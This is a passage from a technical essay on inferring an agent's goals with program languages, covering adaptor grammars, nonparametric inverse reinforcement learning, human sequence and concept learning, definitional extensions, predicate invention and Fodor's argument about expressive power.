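| E, E, C | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| E, E, C, E | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| E, E, C, E, E | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

In V1, the coin fragment is eight times as probable as the enemy fragment because it is one symbol shorter. After five draws, the enemy fragment is seven times as probable as the coin fragment, and its code length has fallen from 12 bits to less than 1. Each use of a fragment makes further uses more likely, which Johnson and colleagues call "rich get richer".

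Fragments that have not yet been drawn become less probable but remain possible. `always not touch key` can come only from a fresh draw, so its probability after the five draws is 1/3 × 1/4,096, or about 1 in 12,000. "Reach the right wall" has no program in V1, so its probability stays at zero however long the process runs.

The number of stored fragments has no limit. With b = 1 and a = 0, which gives a Dirichlet process, on average about 5 of the first 100 draws are fresh, and about 10 of the first 10,000. With a = 0.5, the averages are about 21 and 224. At a = 1 every draw is fresh, and the model is an ordinary grammar again.

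The order of the draws does not affect the probability of the whole sequence. In the example, the sequence would have been just as probable if C had come before the four Es. This property, called exchangeability, matters for the experiments on human learning below, in which order does make a difference.

### Adaptor, fragment and infinite grammars

An adaptor grammar applies the Pitman-Yor process to selected categories of a grammar. A category, or nonterminal, is a type of phrase, such as "goal" or "object", that the grammar can expand in several ways. For each selected category, the model stores the complete subtrees it has already produced and their counts.

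Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with English verbs, using the categories of words, stems and suffixes. After producing "walking", the model can produce "jumping" by building the new stem "jump" out of letters and reusing the suffix "ing". They ran it on about 170,000 verbs from the *Wall Street Journal*, and it correctly split 70% of those they checked. Some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as splitting "eased" into "eas" and "ed". The model learned the stems and suffixes, but Johnson and colleagues supplied the letters and the three categories.

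They also applied the process only to categories that cannot contain themselves, because recursion makes inference harder. In V1 this would rule out the category of goals, since `and` combines two goals into a larger one.

The basic adaptor grammar is also limited to storing complete subtrees, which have no open slots. It could store "touch the coin and never an enemy" and "touch the key and never an enemy" as two separate entries, but not the shared pattern `safely`, which leaves the object open. Fragment grammars, developed by the linguist Timothy O'Donnell, can also store subtrees with open slots. Haggis's fragments have open slots too, such as one for the body of a loop.

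Percy Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein found another way around this problem in 2010. Their programs contain no variables, according to *Harmonizing Program Induction with Rate-Distortion Theory* (Zhou, Nagy and Wu, 2024). Instead, each branching point in the program tree has a router, which sends an incoming argument to the left subtree, the right subtree or both. A function that has not yet received its argument is therefore a complete tree, and the model can store it like any other. `safely` would be a tree whose routers send the object only to the `eventually touch` half, not to the half about enemies. The model uses the same formula as above to choose between reusing a tree and constructing one, and keeps a separate store for each type of program.

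Infinite grammars instead leave the number of categories open, to be determined by the data. For example, a grammar for V1 could divide objects into those to seek and those to avoid, so that `enemy` would be common after `not` and rare elsewhere. However, finished programs still consist of the same eight symbols with the same meanings.

### Reward features and the Indian buffet

Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use no grammar and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each feature is a test of the current state, such as whether an enemy is nearby. An expert usually chooses the features, and the algorithm learns only the weights.

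*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) presents an algorithm that builds some of the features itself. The expert supplies a list of simple tests, called atomic features, and the algorithm combines them into composite features, each of which requires certain atomic features to be true and others to be false. The number of composite features is not set in advance, and the prior is the Indian buffet process, named after a story about customers who choose from an endless row of dishes and prefer those that earlier customers chose. Here, the atomic features are the customers and the composite features are the dishes.

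Suppose that the atomic features are "near the coin", "near an enemy" and "holding the key", and that the setting α, which controls the number of composite features, is 2. The process then works as follows:

1. "Near the coin" starts a random number of composite features, 2 on average.
2. "Near an enemy" joins each of these with probability 1/2 and starts new ones, 1 on average.
3. "Holding the key" joins each existing composite feature with a probability of one third for every atomic feature already in it. It also starts new ones, 2/3 on average.

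A coin flip then determines whether each atomic feature is negated, so one possible result is "near the coin and not near an enemy". The algorithm samples many sets of composite features and weights, favoring those that make the observed behavior more probable.

The process allows for infinitely many composite features, but M atomic features have at most 3ᴹ possible combinations, since each one can be required, negated or left out. Three atomic features, for example, have only 27. Choi and Kim acknowledge this limit but treat the number of composite features as unbounded because the process can produce duplicates and empty combinations.

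The first test of the algorithm used a grid with colored objects. The agent received a reward of 1 when it was less than 3 squares from the first color and less than 2 from the second, −2 when it met only the first condition, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two distance tests can express this reward, because being close to the second color adds 3 to the reward near the first color and nothing elsewhere. In one example, the algorithm found four composite features, while an earlier method, FIRL, needed 21. The two composite features with the largest weights were exactly the two conditions in the true reward.

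The algorithm found a reward that a weighted sum of the atomic features could not express, but only because Choi and Kim had already allowed conjunctions and negations. Any two states with the same results on every atomic test still receive the same reward, just as V1 gives the same score to any two trajectories with the same touch record.

Choi and Kim also applied the algorithm to 500 trips by San Francisco taxis. The atomic features described the type of road, its speed limit, the number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. The algorithm learned, for example, that drivers avoid hard left turns. It correctly predicted 48.7% of the distance they drove, compared with 32.9% for a method that always chose the shortest path. But the best method using only the atomic features reached 46.9%, so the composite features probably contributed little. No combination of these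 features could express that a driver avoided a street because of potholes.

Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, describe Choi and Kim's method as feature selection rather than feature learning, because it assumes that the features are known. Their model also uses the Indian buffet process, but it learns its features from observations. Each feature is a pattern of weights over the measured quantities, such as the speeds and positions of nearby cars. Such a pattern can be a test that nobody wrote down beforehand, but it can involve only what the observations include. The model does not infer a reward. Each feature directly favors certain actions, so it helps explain what a driver responds to but does not specify a goal.

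### An open number of goals

A nonparametric model can also leave open how many different goals underlie a set of behavior. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process to group trajectories by their underlying reward function. Each trajectory either joins an existing group or starts a new one.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) tested this approach on simulated experts in a grid with colored objects. All the reward functions were weighted sums of the same 16 features. With two kinds of expert, the algorithm assigned every trajectory to the correct group. With three, it found the right number of groups but often assigned trajectories to the wrong one, scoring 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

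Part of the explanation is that the default grid contained no blue objects, so the expert that was supposed to seek blue and avoid red could only avoid red, and its behavior overlapped with another expert's. The score was no better on a grid with all the relevant colors, because the experts' paths still overlapped. Even when the language can express every goal, the environment may not give agents with different goals a reason to behave differently.

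Each of these models has an unlimited supply of something, but builds it out of fixed material:

| Model | What has no fixed number | What it is made of |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptor grammar | Stored complete subtrees | Rules of the base grammar |
| Fragment grammar | Stored subtrees, including ones with open slots | Rules of the base grammar |
| Infinite grammar | Categories | The original symbols |
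| Indian buffet process, as Choi and Kim use it | Composite features | The expert's atomic features |
| Dirichlet process over rewards | Reward functions | Weights on the given features |

Johnson and colleagues build this limit into the definition of an adaptor, which may change the probabilities of subtrees but must keep the same support as the base grammar. Storing more fragments can therefore make a goal much easier to find, but it cannot add an atom that the base grammar lacks.

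### How people learn melodies

The strongest evidence that people build up libraries in this way comes from studies of human learning. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, propose a hierarchical adaptor grammar with two libraries. A local library stores pieces of the current melody, and a global library carries useful pieces over to later melodies. The model represents a melody as a series of subprograms, such as one that repeats a note or one that rises step by step from a starting note. The probability that it proposes a subprogram s is roughly proportional to

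n_local(s) + α_local × n_global(s) + α_local × α_global × H(s).

The first two terms count how often s has been used in the current melody and in earlier ones. H(s) is the probability of s under the base grammar, the only source of new subprograms. The model balances the number of wrong notes against program length. It can evaluate only a limited number of candidates and revise only its most recent choices, so it may miss the best program.

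Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 96 people online. Each person learned five melodies in segments of about 15 notes, first by following cues on the screen and then from memory. At the end of each melody, they improvised a continuation.

When playing from memory, people got 46% of the notes wrong on average, compared with 83% for random guessing. They often erred by simplifying, playing notes with a shorter program than the correct ones. These errors were about five times as common as the next most common type, repeating earlier material. People also tended to slow down where the model started a new subprogram, as expected if they were retrieving the melody piece by piece.

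The hierarchical model fit best for 53 of the 96 people, an adaptor grammar with a single library for 21, a fixed grammar for 17, and simple repetition or memorized chunks for the other 5. The hierarchical model also best predicted the continuations, which were not used to fit it. But it was less successful at predicting who would do well on this task, with a correlation of only 0.23 between predicted and actual error rates.

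These results show which programs people find easy, but give little evidence about which programs they can express. One of the model's basic operations stores a sequence of notes exactly as it is, so every melody has a program from the start, though it may be long. A goal language has no equivalent operation, because a record of everything an agent did is not a statement of its goal.

### The order of experience

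Zhou and colleagues argue that what people learn first affects which abstractions they form later. Their experiment does not test this directly, because they did not systematically vary the order of the melodies, which they leave to future work. In their 2024 simulations, the order strongly affected how well an adaptor grammar generalized to new melodies.

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, did vary the order of the examples. In their experiments, a "magic egg" with stripes and spots touches a stick and changes its length. In the main version, the new length is the old length multiplied by the number of stripes, minus the number of spots. The two groups compared here saw the same six examples, three at a time, and the first three stayed on the screen while they studied the rest. One group began with the simpler examples, in which only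 the stripes mattered, and the other began with those that involved both stripes and spots.

After all six examples, the group that began with the simpler ones predicted new cases correctly 44.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the other group. When people had to write down the rule, 37.8% of the first group got it right, compared with 6% of the second. In the first group, 79% of those who had worked out the multiplication from the first three examples later found the full rule. In the second group, 89% began with a complicated guess, and half of these people kept it or made it more complicated after seeing the simpler examples.

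In another version, the evidence fitted two equally complex rules, and people nearly always chose the one that built on what they had learned first. But when Zhao and colleagues reversed the order of the examples, only five people switched to the other rule. People seem to prefer working out the two effects separately and adding them, and this preference partly overrode the influence of the order.

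An adaptor grammar reproduced the main difference between the groups, while a model with a fixed grammar did not, because the fixed-grammar model tended to find the true rule in either order. Order matters in the adaptor grammar because its search is limited. After the first three examples, it stores at most three promising rules and their parts from each round of sampling, and these influence what it tries next. The Pitman-Yor process alone cannot cause the effect because it is exchangeable, so a search that could consider every rule would not depend on order. Researchers building a library from a corpus of goals would face the same problem, and could check for it by processing the corpus in several orders.

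The experiments also show the limits of the base grammar. Zhao and colleagues gave their model addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not "if". Some participants proposed rules that needed it, such as one in which the stick shrinks if there are more stripes than spots and grows if there are fewer. The model could not express some of these rules, so it could not infer that a person believed them. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding "if" to the grammar or starting from more basic operations. They know this is needed because they asked participants to write down their guesses.

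## Shorter descriptions versus greater expressive power

An adaptor grammar over V1 can store any number of fragments and still have no program for "reach the right wall". V2 has a program for the same goal, but it is too long to find. A learned symbol can solve the second problem without solving the first, so it helps to distinguish three properties that a goal may have or lack.

### Expressible, probable and reachable

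A goal is expressible in a language if at least one program in the language scores every trajectory as the goal would. Its prior probability is the total probability of all such programs. The goal is reachable if the search finds one of them within its budget.

A goal that the language cannot express has prior probability zero, and no search in that language will find it. If the grammar gives every rule a positive probability, every expressible goal has a positive probability too, so the support of the prior is exactly the set of expressible goals. An expressible goal's probability may still be far too small for a search to find it in practice. Reachability can also change while expressibility and prior probability stay the same. For example, DreamCoder's neural network changes the order of the search without changing the prior.

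Suppose that a system has learned two abstractions from a corpus of V2 programs:

```
agent-in X = exists y (= (cell X y) 2)
blocked X  = not (exists u (exists v
               (and (> u X) (= (cell u v) 0))))
```

The first is true if the agent is somewhere in column X, and the second if there is no empty cell to the right of column X. "Reach the right wall" then needs only eight symbols:

```
(eventually (exists x (and (agent-in x) (blocked x))))
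```

| Language | Symbols in the program | Description length | Strings of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | no program | none | none |
| V2 | 25 | 125 bits | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| V2 with `agent-in` | 20 | 101 bits | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| V2 with both abstractions | 8 | 41 bits | 2 × 10¹² |

A computer that checks a million strings per second would need about 10²⁴ years to try every 25-symbol string in V2. With both abstractions, it would need three weeks to try every eight-symbol string. The abstractions also change the prior. "Touch the coin" now takes about 15 bits, and its lead over the right wall shrinks from 110 bits to about 25, so roughly five runs past a misplaced coin would cancel that lead instead of 22. The right-wall goal is now more probable and easier to find by search, but V2 could already express it.

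### Definitional extensions

Logicians have exact criteria for a symbol that only abbreviates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives two, both relative to a "ground language" to which someone adds a defined symbol:

- **Eliminability:** every formula that contains the new symbol is provably equivalent to a formula of the ground language.
- **Conservativeness:** the definition does not make it possible to prove any formula of the ground language that was not provable before.

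A definitional extension enlarges a language only with symbols that meet two criteria, eliminability and conservativeness. In a goal language, these criteria are stated in terms of scores instead of proofs. Eliminability requires every program in the enlarged language to have a counterpart in the base language that gives every trajectory the same score. Conservativeness requires existing programs to keep their scores. `safely` meets both criteria. Changing `touch` to include near misses would violate conservativeness, because `eventually touch coin` would then score some trajectories differently.

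A definition can also fail because it leaves a variable unspecified. The encyclopedia's example is a predicate G, where Gx is supposed to mean that x is greater than y and less than 10. Since y is unspecified, G has no definite meaning. `blocked` would have the same fault if its definition mentioned a column without taking that column as an argument. DreamCoder had to avoid this fault when it extracted `map`.

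Even an eliminable symbol may have no equivalent on its own. V1 has no expression that means `safely`, because it can't build a compound test and apply it to an object later. Ordinary first-order logic likewise may have no equivalent for a defined predicate on its own. According to the encyclopedia, such a predicate can still be a new conceptual resource, although no sentence containing it states a new condition on the world. Goal inference scores only complete programs, so for this purpose `safely` is an abbreviation.

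Definitions by pointing, or ostensive definitions, can instead add expressive power. Someone who looks at a bush and announces "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'" may be naming an insect that the language previously had no way to single out. According to the encyclopedia, terms introduced this way can be impossible to eliminate. An atom learned from raw observations could add expressive power to a goal language in a similar way.

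Programming languages need a slightly different standard. In *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages*, Felleisen points out that comparing which functions two languages can compute is useless, since both can usually compute everything computable. He asks instead whether a translator could remove a new construct without changing the rest of the program. For example, `repeat s until e` can always become `s; while not e do s`. Constructs that a fixed template can replace in this way, including `safely`, are "macro-expressible".

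Assignment, which changes the value of a variable while a program runs, is not macro-expressible. In Felleisen's example, a procedure that counts its own transactions can update the count in one place if the language has assignment. Otherwise, the programmer has to add code wherever the program calls the procedure. In the old language, which lacks assignment, calling a function twice and discarding the first result is equivalent to calling it once. Assignment breaks this equivalence because the first call may change what the second one does. Felleisen proves that no template can replace a construct that breaks such an equivalence.

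He also conjectures that programs in a less expressive language contain more repeated patterns, because programmers have to work around the missing constructs. If so, some of the repetition in a corpus may be due to a missing construct, though library learning treats it as a sign of a missing abbreviation. Library learning can shorten each copy of a repeated pattern, but it cannot add the construct that would make the pattern unnecessary.

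### Why abstractions add no goals

Suppose that a library contains the abstractions A₁ to Aₙ, in the order in which the system learned them. The definition of each one uses only base symbols, its own arguments and earlier abstractions. Any program p in the enlarged language then has a counterpart in the base language with the same scores:

1. Find a place where p uses Aₙ and where the arguments do not themselves contain Aₙ.
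2. Replace this use with the definition of Aₙ, with the arguments filled in. (If two variables have the same name, rename one.) The old and new pieces of code have the same value on every trajectory. The score of a program depends only on the values of its parts, so the score of p does not change.
3. The definition does not contain Aₙ, so p now has one use of Aₙ fewer. Repeat until none are left.
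4. Do the same for Aₙ₋₁ and so on down to A₁. The remaining program contains only base symbols.

Every base program is also a program in the enlarged language, so the two languages express the same goals. Felleisen uses the same method to prove a general theorem about programming languages. He replaces the new constructs one at a time and shows that each replacement preserves the program's behavior.

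Programs that use abstractions learned over V1 therefore cannot express the right-wall goal, because they expand into ordinary V1 programs, and no V1 program expresses it. This holds for a corpus of any size and whether DreamCoder, Stitch or some future system learns the library, provided that its abstractions are definitions of this kind.

The expanded program can be very long. If the first of twenty abstractions uses a base symbol twice, and each later one uses the previous abstraction twice, a single use of the last one expands into more than a million symbols.

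The proof assumes that the base language accepts programs of any length. If the designers of V2 allowed at most ten symbols per program, "reach the right wall" would be outside the support of the original language but inside that of the language with both abstractions. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) make this argument about human thought in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*. Their example is a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once. It cannot form a thought that needs six, but if it first names two groups of three symbols, the thought needs only the two names. Abbreviations can therefore add goals to a language with a length limit, though the designers could add the same goals by raising the limit.

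### Why an adaptor grammar keeps the support of its base grammar

An adaptor grammar stores fragments during sampling instead of adding definitions to a language, but a similar argument applies. Each stored fragment was first sampled using the rules of the base grammar and perhaps some fragments stored earlier. Unpacking the stored fragments, starting with the most recent, leaves a derivation that uses only base rules. The base grammar can therefore produce every program that the adaptor grammar can.

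Conversely, every program with a positive probability in the base grammar keeps one as long as the discount a and the concentration b are not both zero, because the next draw then always has some chance of being a fresh one from the base grammar. If both are zero, the process repeats its first fragment forever.

However, it may become much smaller. With the settings of the earlier example, the probability of `always not touch key` would fall from 1 in 4,096 to about 1 in 360,000 if it had not come up in 10,000 draws. In V2, "reach the right wall" would lose probability in the same way if neither the program nor its larger parts had come up.

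Rule and Piantadosi point out that no statistical inference can give probability to a hypothesis that had zero probability under its prior. An adaptor grammar only moves probability among programs that its designers' rules already allowed, though it may appear to acquire new hypotheses because the data influence what it stores.

### Recursion and invented predicates

The substitution proof no longer works if a definition can refer to itself, because each replacement puts the symbol back. Recursion can therefore add goals to a language that lacks it. Suppose V1 also had `if`, a test called `finished` for the end of the trajectory, and `next`, which moves on to the following moment. A recursive definition could then express the goal of touching the coin at an even number of moments:

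```
even = if finished then true
       else if (touch coin) then not (next even)
       else next even
```

Without recursion, no single program in this language gives the right answer for trajectories of every length. Recursion lets a program compute more from its atoms, but the language still cannot express "reach the right wall", because its programs receive only the touch record. Expressing that goal requires an atom that responds to something other than touch.

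Irene Stahl studied this boundary in inductive logic programming, in which a system learns logical rules from examples and background facts. If the system cannot find suitable rules, it can invent a predicate and use it in new ones. In *On the Utility of Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming*, Stahl calls predicate invention useful for a class of languages if at least one learning problem cannot be solved in a language of that class but can be solved after finitely many predicates are added. The enlarged language must obey the same restrictions as the original. Solutions that merely list the positive examples do not count, since they would nearly always be available.

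Stahl proves that predicate invention is never useful in function-free languages. Their rules can contain variables and a fixed list of named individuals but cannot build new objects, such as the number after a given number. Only finitely many different rules therefore matter, so a finite set of non-recursive rules can replace even a recursive predicate.

The result depends on the fixed list of individuals. In one of Stahl's examples, the task is to define "male ancestor" for a known group of people, using the predicates "male" and "parent". A program with only these two predicates is enough for that group, but it generally predicts nothing about anyone else. A definition that works for any number of people needs a recursive predicate such as "ancestor".

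V2 is in a similar position because it has names for only sixteen columns and sixteen rows. On this grid, a V2 program could express the goal of always keeping an open path to the exit by listing every arrangement of cells that contains such a path, but the list would be extremely long. A recursive definition is short: a cell is connected to the exit if it is next to the exit, or next to an empty cell that is connected to it. If levels could be any size, no list would be complete, and recursion would let the language express a goal it otherwise couldn't.

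Predicate invention can add expressive power in Horn logic, a more general rule language that can build new objects. For example, a system given facts about the multiplication of natural numbers cannot define multiplication using only 0 and a function that gives the next number, but it can if it invents addition. According to Stahl, any predicate that is necessary in this sense must be recursive, because otherwise its definition could replace it and the original language would have been enough.

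The right predicates always exist if the form of the rules is unrestricted. Stahl, in *Predicate Invention in ILP*, cites a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1952. If a computer could list a set of formulas one by one, even if the list never ends, then a finite set of axioms can derive the whole set, given enough additional predicates. Kleene's proof constructs these predicates whether or not they are needed, and it does not provide a practical learning method. Stahl also proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the existing vocabulary is sufficient. A system that fails to find a program may lack a predicate, or it may only need to search longer. Stahl returns to this decision problem in *The Appropriateness of Predicate Invention as Bias Shift Operation in ILP* (1995).

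Some languages limit the size or form of each rule, and inventing predicates is useful there too, mostly as a way around the limit. If a rule can have only two conditions, a system can express a rule with three by inventing a predicate that stands for the last two. Such predicates serve the same purpose as the names in the five-symbol mind. Stahl notes that most of them are unnecessary in a strict logical sense, since they could be replaced by their definitions.

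In a familiar example, Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2015) consider a system that has to learn "ancestor" from facts about fathers and mothers. They say it must learn a recursive definition and invent "parent" at the same time. But Stahl writes the recursive step without "parent", using one rule for fathers and another for mothers. Inventing "parent" makes the definition shorter, and perhaps easier to find, while the recursion provides the expressive power.

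### Universal languages and the size of a constant

A Turing-universal language can express every possible computation. Most ordinary programming languages are universal, apart from practical limits on memory. A universal goal language can already express every goal that is computable from its inputs, so adding an abstraction or a recursive predicate cannot make new goals expressible. However, it cannot express "reach the right wall" if its programs receive only the touch record instead of the screen.

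A change of universal language also has a limited effect on description length. Let K_A(g) be the length in bits of the shortest program for goal g in language A. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every goal g,

K_A(g) ≤ K_B(g) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in A that runs B programs. One exists because A is universal. The interpreter followed by the shortest B program for g is a program for g in A. The interpreter's length, c, is the same for every goal. Exchanging A and B gives a limit in the other direction. If B is A with a library, the interpreter can be little more than the library's definitions, stated once at the start of the program.

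Rule and Piantadosi use this result to argue that the amount of information in a concept is relatively objective. They add that the choice of language still matters in practice because minds have finite resources. Both points apply to goal inference. A difference of c bits changes the prior odds between two goals by a factor of up to 2ᶜ, which enough observations can outweigh. But a longer program is harder to find. If the search tries shorter programs first, c extra bits multiply the number of candidates by about 2ᶜ.

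DreamCoder's sorting program shows how much a learned library can shorten search. The system built a library of about 20 operations while working through 109 list-processing tasks. One operation finds the nth largest number in a list, using learned operations for finding the maximum and filtering a list. After six cycles of learning, the system could sort a list by taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. This program makes five calls and takes under 10 minutes to find. Without the library, the equivalent program makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it would take more than 10⁷² years.

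The two search times differ by a factor of at least 5 × 10⁷⁶, or about 2²⁵⁵. This overstates the effect of the library, since a trained neural network guided the faster search. Still, 255 bits is only about the length of 32 characters of plain text. That difference separates a program that takes minutes to find from one that nobody would ever find, but it is negligible in a theory that compares description lengths only up to a constant.

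The language could already express sorting before the library was learned, and the library put it within reach of the search. For a researcher with a fixed computing budget, making a goal reachable may matter as much as making it expressible. The distinction matters when a search fails, because more abstractions might bring the goal within reach in V2, but no number of them would help in V1, which can't express it.

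### Fodor's argument that learning cannot add expressive power

The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a more general conclusion about human learning. In 1975, he argued that nobody can learn a language more expressive than one they already know. He was mainly concerned with the "language of thought", the internal system of symbols in which, on his view, people think. In Rule and Piantadosi's account, the argument runs roughly as follows:

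1. Learning a concept consists of forming hypotheses about it and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if its language of thought can already express that hypothesis.
3. If the new concept is a combination of known concepts, the language could already express it.
4. If the new concept is primitive, no combination of known concepts expresses it, so the learner cannot state the right hypothesis without already having the concept.
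5. Therefore, learning cannot increase the expressive power of the language of thought.

The second premise corresponds to the rule that inference cannot enlarge the support of a prior, and the third to the substitution proof. Fodor regards what most psychologists call concept learning as a change in beliefs about concepts the learner already has.

Fodor later extended the argument. In 1981, he added the empirical premise that almost no everyday concept can be defined in simpler terms. If most concepts are primitive, and nobody can learn a primitive concept, then most concepts must be innate, including "carburetor". Fodor admitted that he was not convinced himself. In 2008, he argued that people cannot learn even combined concepts. To test the hypothesis that certain things are the green or triangular ones, a learner must already be able to think of things as green or triangular. He still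 allowed that people acquire concepts without learning them. He suggested that they first learn a stereotype, which a brain process other than learning then turns into a concept.

Several replies reject the first premise. Samet and Flanagan point out that people learn many things without testing hypotheses, such as how to shoot a free throw. But according to Rule and Piantadosi, Samet and Flanagan do not explain how someone could learn a concept this way. Margolis and Laurence suggest that a child who sees an unfamiliar kind of animal creates a new symbol for it, guided by a tendency to classify things by shape. On their account, the symbol means "dog" because dogs bring it to mind, and it needs no definition. They regard this as a sketch rather than a finished theory.

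Weiskopf describes a related mechanism. Someone who has never heard of sandwiches might first think of one as "the thing I had for lunch" and then form a lasting symbol for things of that kind. The symbol represents a property the person may have been unable to represent before, because being a sandwich is different from being what that person had for lunch. This is close to an ostensive definition, since the description picks out an object and the symbol gets its meaning from that object.

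Other replies concern reachability. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children acquire number concepts by linking the counting words they have memorized to their mental representations of small sets. The philosopher Georges Rey replies that this increases only a child's "functioning psychological expressive power" and leaves "semantic expressive power" unchanged. Rey's two terms correspond closely to what is reachable and what is expressible. Deigan argues that a learner that generates hypotheses at random does not really have a concept until it has stored the hypothesis under a label, because it might otherwise take a very long time to come across the same hypothesis again.

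Rule and Piantadosi reject the assumption that a mind could become more expressive in principle. They argue that human minds are probably Turing-universal, partly because people can understand and reason about universal systems such as programming languages. If concepts are computations, a universal mind with unlimited resources can already express every concept. Real minds have limited memory and time, so naming groups of symbols does extend what they can express.

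They also reject the premise from 1981. A concept that cannot be defined in terms of other concepts must still consist of simpler computations, just as a character in a computer file consists of bits. A learner could therefore build a new concept out of parts that are not concepts. Neither this reply nor the one about universality fully answers the 2008 version, which does not depend on whether concepts are primitive.

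Finally, they propose treating possession of a concept as a matter of degree. T(c) is the total information needed to specify concept c, and R(c) is the part the learner still has to obtain from the environment to select it. The learner possesses the concept to the degree T(c) − R(c).

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with three word processors that can produce exactly the same texts, including *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist has to supply nearly all of those bits. With nineteen unlabeled buttons that each insert one chapter, the typist has to supply only the chapters' order, which takes about 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, apparently because they used a natural logarithm.)

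This measure also works for goals. With the 125-bit program in V2 as the total, the original V2 has 0 bits of "reach the right wall", and V2 with both abstractions has about 84. For V1, R is infinite, because no amount of information could select a program that does not exist in V1. Rule and Piantadosi say that R is also infinite for "carburetor" in the learning mechanism that the indigo bunting, a migratory bird, uses to find the north star.

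Fodor's 1975 argument is more convincing for goal languages like V1 than for people. It is debatable whether people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, but a system that searches for goal programs and scores them against behavior does. V1 is also far from universal, so Rule and Piantadosi's main reply does not apply to it.

V1 can still be usefully extended despite this argument, because expressive power is relative to a starting language. Suppose researchers train a neural network on screenshots to recognize when the agent is at the right wall, and add its output to V1 as a new atom. Fodor could object that nothing is new, since the network's architecture determined in advance which tests it could learn. Rule and Piantadosi accept this point about neural networks in general. But the objection applies to V1 and the network together. The new atom gives V1 a short program for a goal that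 V1 alone could not express before.

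## Why learned primitives tend to repeat favored goals

Library learning cannot give V1 a program for "reach the right wall", but it does change which of V1's existing goals a search finds first. The goals that gain most usually resemble those already in the corpus. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The corpus contains only programs that people or a search procedure have found in the current language.
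2. Compression names the patterns that recur in that corpus.
3. Each new name shortens the goals that use it, which raises their prior probability and moves them forward in the search.
4. A search with a limited budget then spends it on these goals and neglects the rest.

The programs the search finds become the next corpus, and the cycle repeats. If all four premises hold, a growing library strengthens the preferences the designers built into the language when they chose its symbols.

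### Two goals of equal length

Suppose a familiar goal and an unusual goal each need ten symbols in V1, or 30 bits, so neither starts with an advantage. Only the familiar goal's program contains a pattern that is common in the corpus. Library learning names this pattern, and each use of the name saves six symbols, as with `safely`. Adding the name brings the language to nine symbols, at 3.17 bits each.

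| Goal | Length in V1 | Length with the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar goal | 10 symbols, 30 bits | 4 symbols, 12.7 bits |
| Unusual goal | 10 symbols, 30 bits | 10 symbols, 31.7 bits |

The difference is 19 bits, so the odds have gone from even to about 2¹⁹ to 1, or roughly 530,000 to 1, before anyone has observed the agent.

The new name also affects the search. In V1, a search that tries the shortest strings first finds both goals within 1.2 billion strings. With the name, it finds the familiar goal within 7,400 strings but may need 3.9 billion to find the unusual one. A budget of 1.3 billion strings, which was enough for both goals in V1, now covers only a quarter of the ten-symbol strings, so the search may miss the unusual goal.

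Each abstraction added to the language slightly lengthens the encoding of an unusual goal that does not use it. After 24 abstractions, the language has 32 symbols, so each symbol takes 5 bits and the same ten-symbol program takes 50 bits.

Observations can reverse the odds. If the unusual goal is the true one and each trajectory favors it by 2 bits, about ten trajectories are enough to cancel the 19 bits, provided that the search has found the goal. But if both goals predict the same behavior in every situation the researchers have observed, more trajectories from the same situations won't help, as with "touch the coin" and "reach the right wall" on CoinRun's training levels.

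### A learner that got stuck

*Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery* (Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues, 2013) reports this kind of cycle in the Exploration-Compression algorithm, a forerunner of DreamCoder. In each round, the algorithm tries a fixed number of the most probable programs in its current grammar, then compresses those that solve a task.

One experiment used 272 logic tasks, covering functions of up to three inputs. The only logical operation was NAND, which is true unless both of its inputs are true. NAND can build every logical function, so the base language could express a solution to every task. Yet with 2,000 programs per round, most of the ten runs got stuck after solving about half of the tasks, while several others did much better. Dechter and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's "circular nature", because it inspects only the region of the solution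 space typical of solutions it has already found.

The same cycle can work well when the early solutions help solve later problems. Another experiment used 1,000 polynomials of degree two or less. Trying 150,000 expressions from the initial grammar solved only 27 of them. The learner solved nearly all of them by trying a total of 150,000 expressions over 15 rounds.

The algorithm relied on easy tasks to get started. Removing either the constant functions or the linear ones did no harm, but removing both caused a sharp drop in performance. When the tasks included only quadratics with coefficients greater than 1, the algorithm solved nothing in the first round, so it had nothing to compress and never improved. In a goal language, the goals found in the first search would similarly influence which others could be found later.

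Zenkner and colleagues tested how a learned library performs on tasks unlike those it was learned from. Their system learned abstractions from handwritten list problems. With the library, it solved 53.6% of other handwritten problems in one half of the data and 39.6% in the other, compared with 50.2% and 36.0% without it. On computer-generated problems, the library made no significant difference to the number solved. Where both versions found a solution, the average time was 3.62 seconds with the library and 1.37 seconds without it.

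*Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) also warns that poor abstractions can do harm because they enlarge the search space. In Zenkner and colleagues' experiment the harm was small, since an ill-suited library slowed the search but did not leave more problems unsolved. The degree of neglect in the fourth premise therefore depends on how close a goal already was to the limit of the budget.

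### Corpora that the designers did not choose

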